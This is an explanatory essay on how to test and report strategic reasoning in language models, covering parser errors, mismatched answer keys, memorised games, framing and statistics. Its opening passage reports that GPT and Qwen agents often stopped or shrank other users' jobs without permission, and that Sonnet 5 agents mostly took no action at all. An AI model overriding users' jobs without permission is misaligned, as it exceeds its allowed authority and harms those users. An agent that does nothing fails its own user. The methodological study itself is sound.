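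These scores don't measure whether each agent made the best choice for its own user. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever took any action fell from 66% to 10%. This looks bad for both the user and the group, since an agent that does nothing completes none of its user's jobs. GPT and Qwen agents often stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission, which is more ambiguous because the group usually scored higher when this happened.

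Some failures came from timing. In the group orders and bookings, one user made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. That request almost always reached the agent that placed the order, but the agent had seen it before committing in only 47% to 67% of cases. Failures where the agent hadn't yet seen the request are weak evidence of poor reasoning.

Better instructions also made a large difference. In the clinic, agents had to find urgent appointments for patients and rebook anyone they displaced. Opus 5's success rate rose from 70.5% to 95.3% when the agents were told to insist on same-day appointments, act on information from other callers and book before ending the call. The coordinator, which didn't receive these instructions, succeeded 84.3% of the time.

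A test should therefore report both individual and group results. For each agent, the examiner can estimate how much its user would have gained if the agent had acted differently, allowing for the others' reactions. For the group, the examiner can report the total payoff as a share of the highest possible total. A developer who sees only a poor group score can't tell whether to improve the agents' reasoning or change the rules they work under.

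The examiner also has to decide who is in the group. Two pricing agents that keep prices near the monopoly level score well if the group is only the sellers, but badly if it includes their customers.

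## Checking that the test measures what it claims

A test with a sensible game, opponent pool and scoring rule can still give wrong results if the software misreads the answers or the answer key is for a slightly different game. These mistakes are easy to miss because they can produce plausible and even interesting findings.

Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) describe in unusual detail how they checked their own work in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*. They had seven language models play 1,855 games in February 2026 and published a first version of the results. They then checked that version against the models' raw answers and withdrew several of their main findings.

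### Empty answers recorded as choices

The researchers limited each answer to 1,024 tokens, which are words or parts of words. Some models reason in hidden text before answering, and this text counted toward the limit. Kimi K2 Thinking usually ran out of tokens before writing a usable answer. The program that extracts a choice from each answer then filled in a default move without marking the answer as missing.

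| Game | Default move | Share of Kimi K2's decisions |
|---|---|---|
| **Bluffing game** | The lowest claim, which is never a bluff | 99.5% |
| **Repeated prisoner's dilemma** | Defect | 78% |
| **Sealed-bid auction** | Half the item's value, which is the equilibrium bid | 88.8% |

These defaults made Kimi K2 look like a skilled strategist. Its cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma seemed to fall from 77% to 5%, which the first version called "strategic defection timing". In the auction, it seemed to bid almost perfectly.

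The error also distorted the ratings of models that had answered normally. In the bluffing game, easy wins over models that weren't really playing raised the other models' ratings by 43 to 176 points. The first version reported a correlation of −0.95 between skill at bluffing and skill at judging what a partner knows. Only four models had enough valid answers to measure both skills, which is too few to establish whether there is a trade-off between them.

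An examiner can catch this problem before the test by giving the parser an empty answer and a truncated one, and checking that it records both as missing. After the test, the examiner should compare the recorded moves with the raw answers, especially if one model's recorded move is almost always the same.

If a model runs out of tokens mainly in difficult situations, leaving out the missing answers will make it look better than it is. It is better to raise the token limit and repeat the unfinished decisions. If too few valid answers remain, the examiner should withhold the score, as Kingston and colleagues did with some belief scores.

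Scoring code can fail too. Pechon-Elkins and Chun tested models on a game in which two players tried to say the same word. Their code always gave both players the same score, so every game was a draw and every model's rating was exactly 1500. In the first version of their paper, they took this as a sign that the models found coordination trivially easy. An examiner can detect such a fault by running the scoring code on invented results for a strong player and a weak one.

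### An answer key for a different game

In the bluffing game, each player draws a private value from 1 to 6 and claims to have that value or a higher one. The player with the higher claim earns 3 points, and each player earns 1 if they tie. Players can also challenge each other's claims. A challenger who catches a bluff gains 4 points and the bluffer loses 4, while a challenger who accuses an honest player loses 2 and the honest player gains 2.

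The first version of the study based its answer key on payoffs that the models never faced. Those payoffs included points for the value a player claimed, and the study used them to calculate that players with a value of 1, 2 or 3 should bluff 34.0% of the time.

For the game actually played, Pechon-Elkins and Chun found an equilibrium in which the rate is two thirds. Players with a 1 or 2 always bluff, and everyone else is honest. A player with a 1 claims 5 or 6 with equal probability, and a player with a 2 claims 3 or 4. A claim of 6 therefore comes from an honest player with probability 1/6 and from a bluffer with probability 1/6 × 1/2 = 1/12, so one in three is a bluff. Challenging it earns 1/3 × 4 − 2/3 × 2 = 0 on average, so the opponent is indifferent between challenging and not.

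The first version also reported that the models' bluffing came within 4% of the 34.0% target. The recorded rate fell to 34.4% by the last two rounds, but largely because the parser's default moves were never bluffs. Among valid answers, the rate in those rounds was 51.5%.

Even the corrected rate is a poor measure of how well a model played, because a model could be far from the two-thirds rate and still lose very little. Against an equilibrium opponent, a player with a 1 or 2 loses only a quarter of a point on average by being honest, and a player with a 3 earns the same whether or not it is honest.

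Pechon-Elkins and Chun tested their solver on games with known solutions, such as matching pennies. They also used a separate calculation to confirm that neither player could gain by departing from the equilibrium the solver found. These checks can't detect wrong payoffs in the solver's input. An examiner can avoid that mistake by generating the prompt, the scoring code and the solver's input from the same payoff table.

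Tied payoffs can cause problems even when the payoff table is correct. Sinishaw and colleagues warn that exact ties can stall a solver, so they added small random amounts to the payoffs of their three-action games while solving them. But a game with ties may have many equilibria, and a tiny change in payoffs can make the solver return a very different one.

For this reason, it is safer to score a strategy by how much players could gain against it than by its distance from the solver's answer. Nie, Luo and colleagues prove in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* that such a score is stable under payoff changes in two-player zero-sum games. For any fixed pair of strategies, the total amount the two players could gain by switching changes by at most twice the largest change in any payoff.

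The examiner should also check that the prompt doesn't reveal the answer. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) discloses that its description of the prisoner's dilemma stated the Nash equilibrium.

### Backward induction without a known last round

In the first version of their study, Pechon-Elkins and Chun compared the models' play in the repeated prisoner's dilemma with that of players who defect in every round. That standard comes from backward induction, which means reasoning back from a known last round.

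The first version said the number of rounds was random, with a maximum that the players knew. In fact, every game lasted 15 rounds, and the prompt showed only the current round number. The argument against cooperating didn't apply, so a player could reasonably cooperate to keep the other player cooperating. The models cooperated in 89% to 95% of their valid decisions. The corrected version reports these rates without calling them a departure from equilibrium.

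An examiner can find such errors by reading the exact prompt and listing what a player could know from it. To test backward induction, the prompt has to state which round is the last. When Teo told the models this, they still didn't start defecting.

### Comparing theories with a simple habit

A model's choices can resemble a theory's predictions without the model reasoning as the theory describes. Pechon-Elkins and Chun tested for this by comparing several theories with a simpler explanation, that each model bluffs at a fixed rate when it has a value of 3 or less. They measured that rate in 70% of each model's games and used it to predict the model's choices in the other 30%, repeating this with five different splits of the games.

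For all five models with usable data, the fitted rate predicted the held-out choices at least as well as every equilibrium model. The equilibrium's overall rate of two thirds did about as well as the fitted rate for Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3, but their own rates, 73% and 63%, happened to be close to two thirds.

The equilibrium poorly predicted how often Claude Haiku bluffed with each value. The model bluffed 50% of the time with a 1, 82% with a 2 and 88% with a 3, whereas an equilibrium player always bluffs with a 1 or 2 and never with a 3.

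This is good evidence against equilibrium play, but it doesn't show that the models ignored their payoffs. The researchers fitted the logit formula, whose precision parameter depends on the units of payoff, and it did worse than the fitted rate, but they still used the payoffs from the first version. A fairer test would use the payoffs the models saw.

### Games the model may have memorised

A model can answer correctly because it remembers a famous game. Some developers may train models on these games directly. *GIFT* (2026), for example, uses the prisoner's dilemma, chicken and the stag hunt as training material.

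To reduce the role of memory, Nie and colleagues generated unnamed two-player zero-sum games with random whole-number payoffs from −9 to 9. They asked Qwen3.5-9B for both players' equilibrium strategies in 50 games of each size. The model had four attempts at each game. It succeeded if, in its best attempt, the gains each player could make by being the only one to switch strategies added up to less than a fifth of the gap between the highest and lowest payoffs.

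The model succeeded in 34% of games with two actions per player, 18% with three and 2% with five. A simple rule that picks the action with the best worst-case outcome succeeded in 72%, 74% and 28%, respectively. Showing the model three solved examples reduced its success rate in the two-action games to 10%.

Nie and colleagues report perfect accuracy on textbook games and conclude that the model had memorised them. The results support this only weakly, because the paper gives no breakdown of the textbook results and the new games may have been harder. Formatting can also cause failures. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, gave valid answers only 8% of the time. Leading models did well on GENSTRAT's generated games, which is another reason not to apply these figures to current systems in general.

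In *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues instead altered familiar games. In their 16-round prisoner's dilemma, each player earned 4 per round if both cooperated and 2 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 6 and the other player earned 1. They then changed the action names to Stag and Hare, changed the payoffs to those of a stag hunt, or did both. In the stag hunt, each player earned 6 if both cooperated, and a lone defector earned 4.

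When Claude 3.7 Sonnet played copies of itself, it scored 64 in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma and 96 with stag hunt payoffs, the most that two cooperating players can earn in each game. Georgousis and colleagues interpret the 96 as a sign that strong models understood the new incentives. But a model that cooperated with its copy in every round would get both scores even if it ignored the payoffs. DeepSeek R1 averaged 37 in the first game and 44 in the second, so it rarely reached the cooperative outcome in either.

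The researchers also tripled the stakes when paper meets rock in rock-paper-scissors, and expected a model that understood the change to shift toward the actions with higher rewards. But in equilibrium, players choose scissors three fifths of the time and rock and paper one fifth each. Scissors becomes more common even though its own payoffs haven't changed, because it beats paper, which now threatens a larger loss. Scoring any shift toward paper as correct would therefore be a mistake.

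The available remedies detect different problems:

| Remedy | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| **Rename the actions** | Reliance on familiar names | A model that recognises the payoffs |
| **Change the numbers but keep their order** | Reliance on exact numbers | A remembered answer that is still correct |
| **Make the remembered answer unprofitable** | Reliance on the remembered answer | A model that recognises another famous game |
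| **Generate new games** | Difficulty with unfamiliar games | Whether memory or difficulty caused the failure |

Affonso's platform includes prisoner's dilemmas in which a lone defector earns 4, 6 or 7 instead of 5. Defection is still dominant in a single round of each, so a model can answer correctly by remembering the standard answer. Changing the payoffs can also make taking turns defecting better than always cooperating. When the lone defector earns 7 and the other player earns nothing, two players who take turns average 3.5 each, compared with 3 if they always cooperate.

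The best evidence comes from games where a memorized answer differs from the best choice under the actual payoffs. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) makes cooperation the dominant choice in a repeated dilemma. It also changes the ultimatum game so that a responder who rejects an offer gets 40 points. A responder who cares only about points should then reject an offer of 33, but should accept it in the ordinary game, where a responder who rejects gets nothing.

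That study also gives responders a fixed set of offers from 10 to 50 points, because a model that makes offers to itself might never face one for which the two versions have different answers. An examiner should run the original, renamed and altered versions with the same answer format. A model that fails only when the remembered answer becomes unprofitable is probably relying on memory.

### Framing and action labels

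Pechon-Elkins and Chun described the bluffing game in three ways and had two models play copies of themselves, with ten games for each description. The first version reported that bluffing disappeared when they removed the story. This was another software error. The new prompts didn't save the history that the analysis needed, and the program reported the missing data as zero. These are the corrected bluffing rates for values of 3 or less:

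| Model | Original story | Formal description | Payoffs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o-mini** | 7.9% | 67.4% | 65.0% |
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 58.8% | 58.9% | 57.7% |

The description made a large difference to GPT-4o-mini and almost none to Claude Haiku. The cause is unclear, because only the original prompt used the word "bluff", and the new prompts displayed the range of allowed claims more prominently.

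An examiner can also check whether framing effects grow when both players can react. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* compares neutral, moral and risk-based descriptions of a prisoner's dilemma, with 30 runs per condition. It measures the framing effect first when a model plays against four fixed programs, and then when two models play each other. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) also compares these three descriptions of the same payoffs.

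Moral language may also change what the player thinks it should value, so the examiner should state the same objective in every version.

Action names need a similar check. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) replaced the usual options in rock-paper-scissors because models may favour certain names and numbers. Models can favour new names too, so examiners should randomly assign names to actions. *Strategy, Not Payoffs* (2026) does this. For each pairing of a model and a type of game, it also runs 2,000 trials and generates a new game for each one. Examiners should also save each assignment so they can check afterwards whether the model favoured one name.

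### Repeated sampling and related errors

Asking a model the same question 100 times shows how much its answer varies, but not how well it would do in other games. The examiner needs both repeated answers and a range of games.

Reports should also state how many attempts a model gets. After Nie and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on smaller games, it solved 61% of the five-action games when they counted the best of four answers, but only 33% when they counted the first.

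Decisions within a game are often related, because an early defection can affect every later round. If each game has m decisions and the correlation between any two of them is ρ, then n decisions provide about as much information as n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. For example, 100 games of ten rounds give 1,000 decisions. If ρ is 0.5, they provide about as much information as 182 independent decisions, and the margin of error for a rate near 50% rises from 3.1 to 7.3 percentage points.

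One solution is to resample whole games when calculating uncertainty. Shadarevian and colleagues did this when they analysed 66,306 decisions from only 24 games.

The standard errors for the framing results above treat every decision as independent, so they are probably too small. For GPT-4o-mini, however, the difference between the original story and either new description would still be more than three standard errors even if each of the ten games counted as a single observation.

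### What a report should state

A reader needs the following information to judge a claim about strategic rationality:

- **Objective:** what the prompt told the system to maximise.
- **Information:** what the system knew about the payoffs, past play, its opponent and the number of rounds.
- **Answer key:** which choices counted as correct, and what this assumes about preferences and beliefs.
- **Opponents:** who they were and exactly how they chose.
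- **Invalid responses:** how many there were for each model, and what the software did with them.
- **Solver check:** how the researchers confirmed that the solution and scores match the payoffs in the prompt.
- **Uncertainty:** how many separate games the result rests on, and how the researchers allowed for related decisions.

In the first version of their paper, Georgousis and colleagues claimed that Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek R1 did substantially worse in the prisoner's dilemma when only the action names changed. The objective was clear because the prompt instructed the models to maximise their points. It also gave the payoffs and past moves, but its template doesn't include the number of rounds.

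The paper treats a higher score as better strategy. But two models that both defect will score less than two that cooperate, even though neither defector has clearly made a mistake. The "tit-for-tat" opponent also has a misleading name. It plays the best reply to the other player's last move instead of copying it, and in the prisoner's dilemma the best reply is always to defect.

Under 1% of each model's moves were invalid. But the paper gives a limit of 50 output tokens, and it isn't clear whether that limit included the models' reasoning.

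The most serious problem is that the scores don't match the payoffs. In the table for renamed actions, pairs of models often score 96 each, but two players can earn at most 128 between them under the original payoffs. The table for new names and new payoffs has many scores of 64, which is what cooperating players would earn under the original payoffs. The researchers seem to have swapped the two tables.

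If we switch them back, renaming the actions lowers each model's average score against a copy of itself, from 49 to 41 for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 37 to 33 for DeepSeek R1, without special reasoning instructions. Each average comes from only five games, and both differences could be due to chance.
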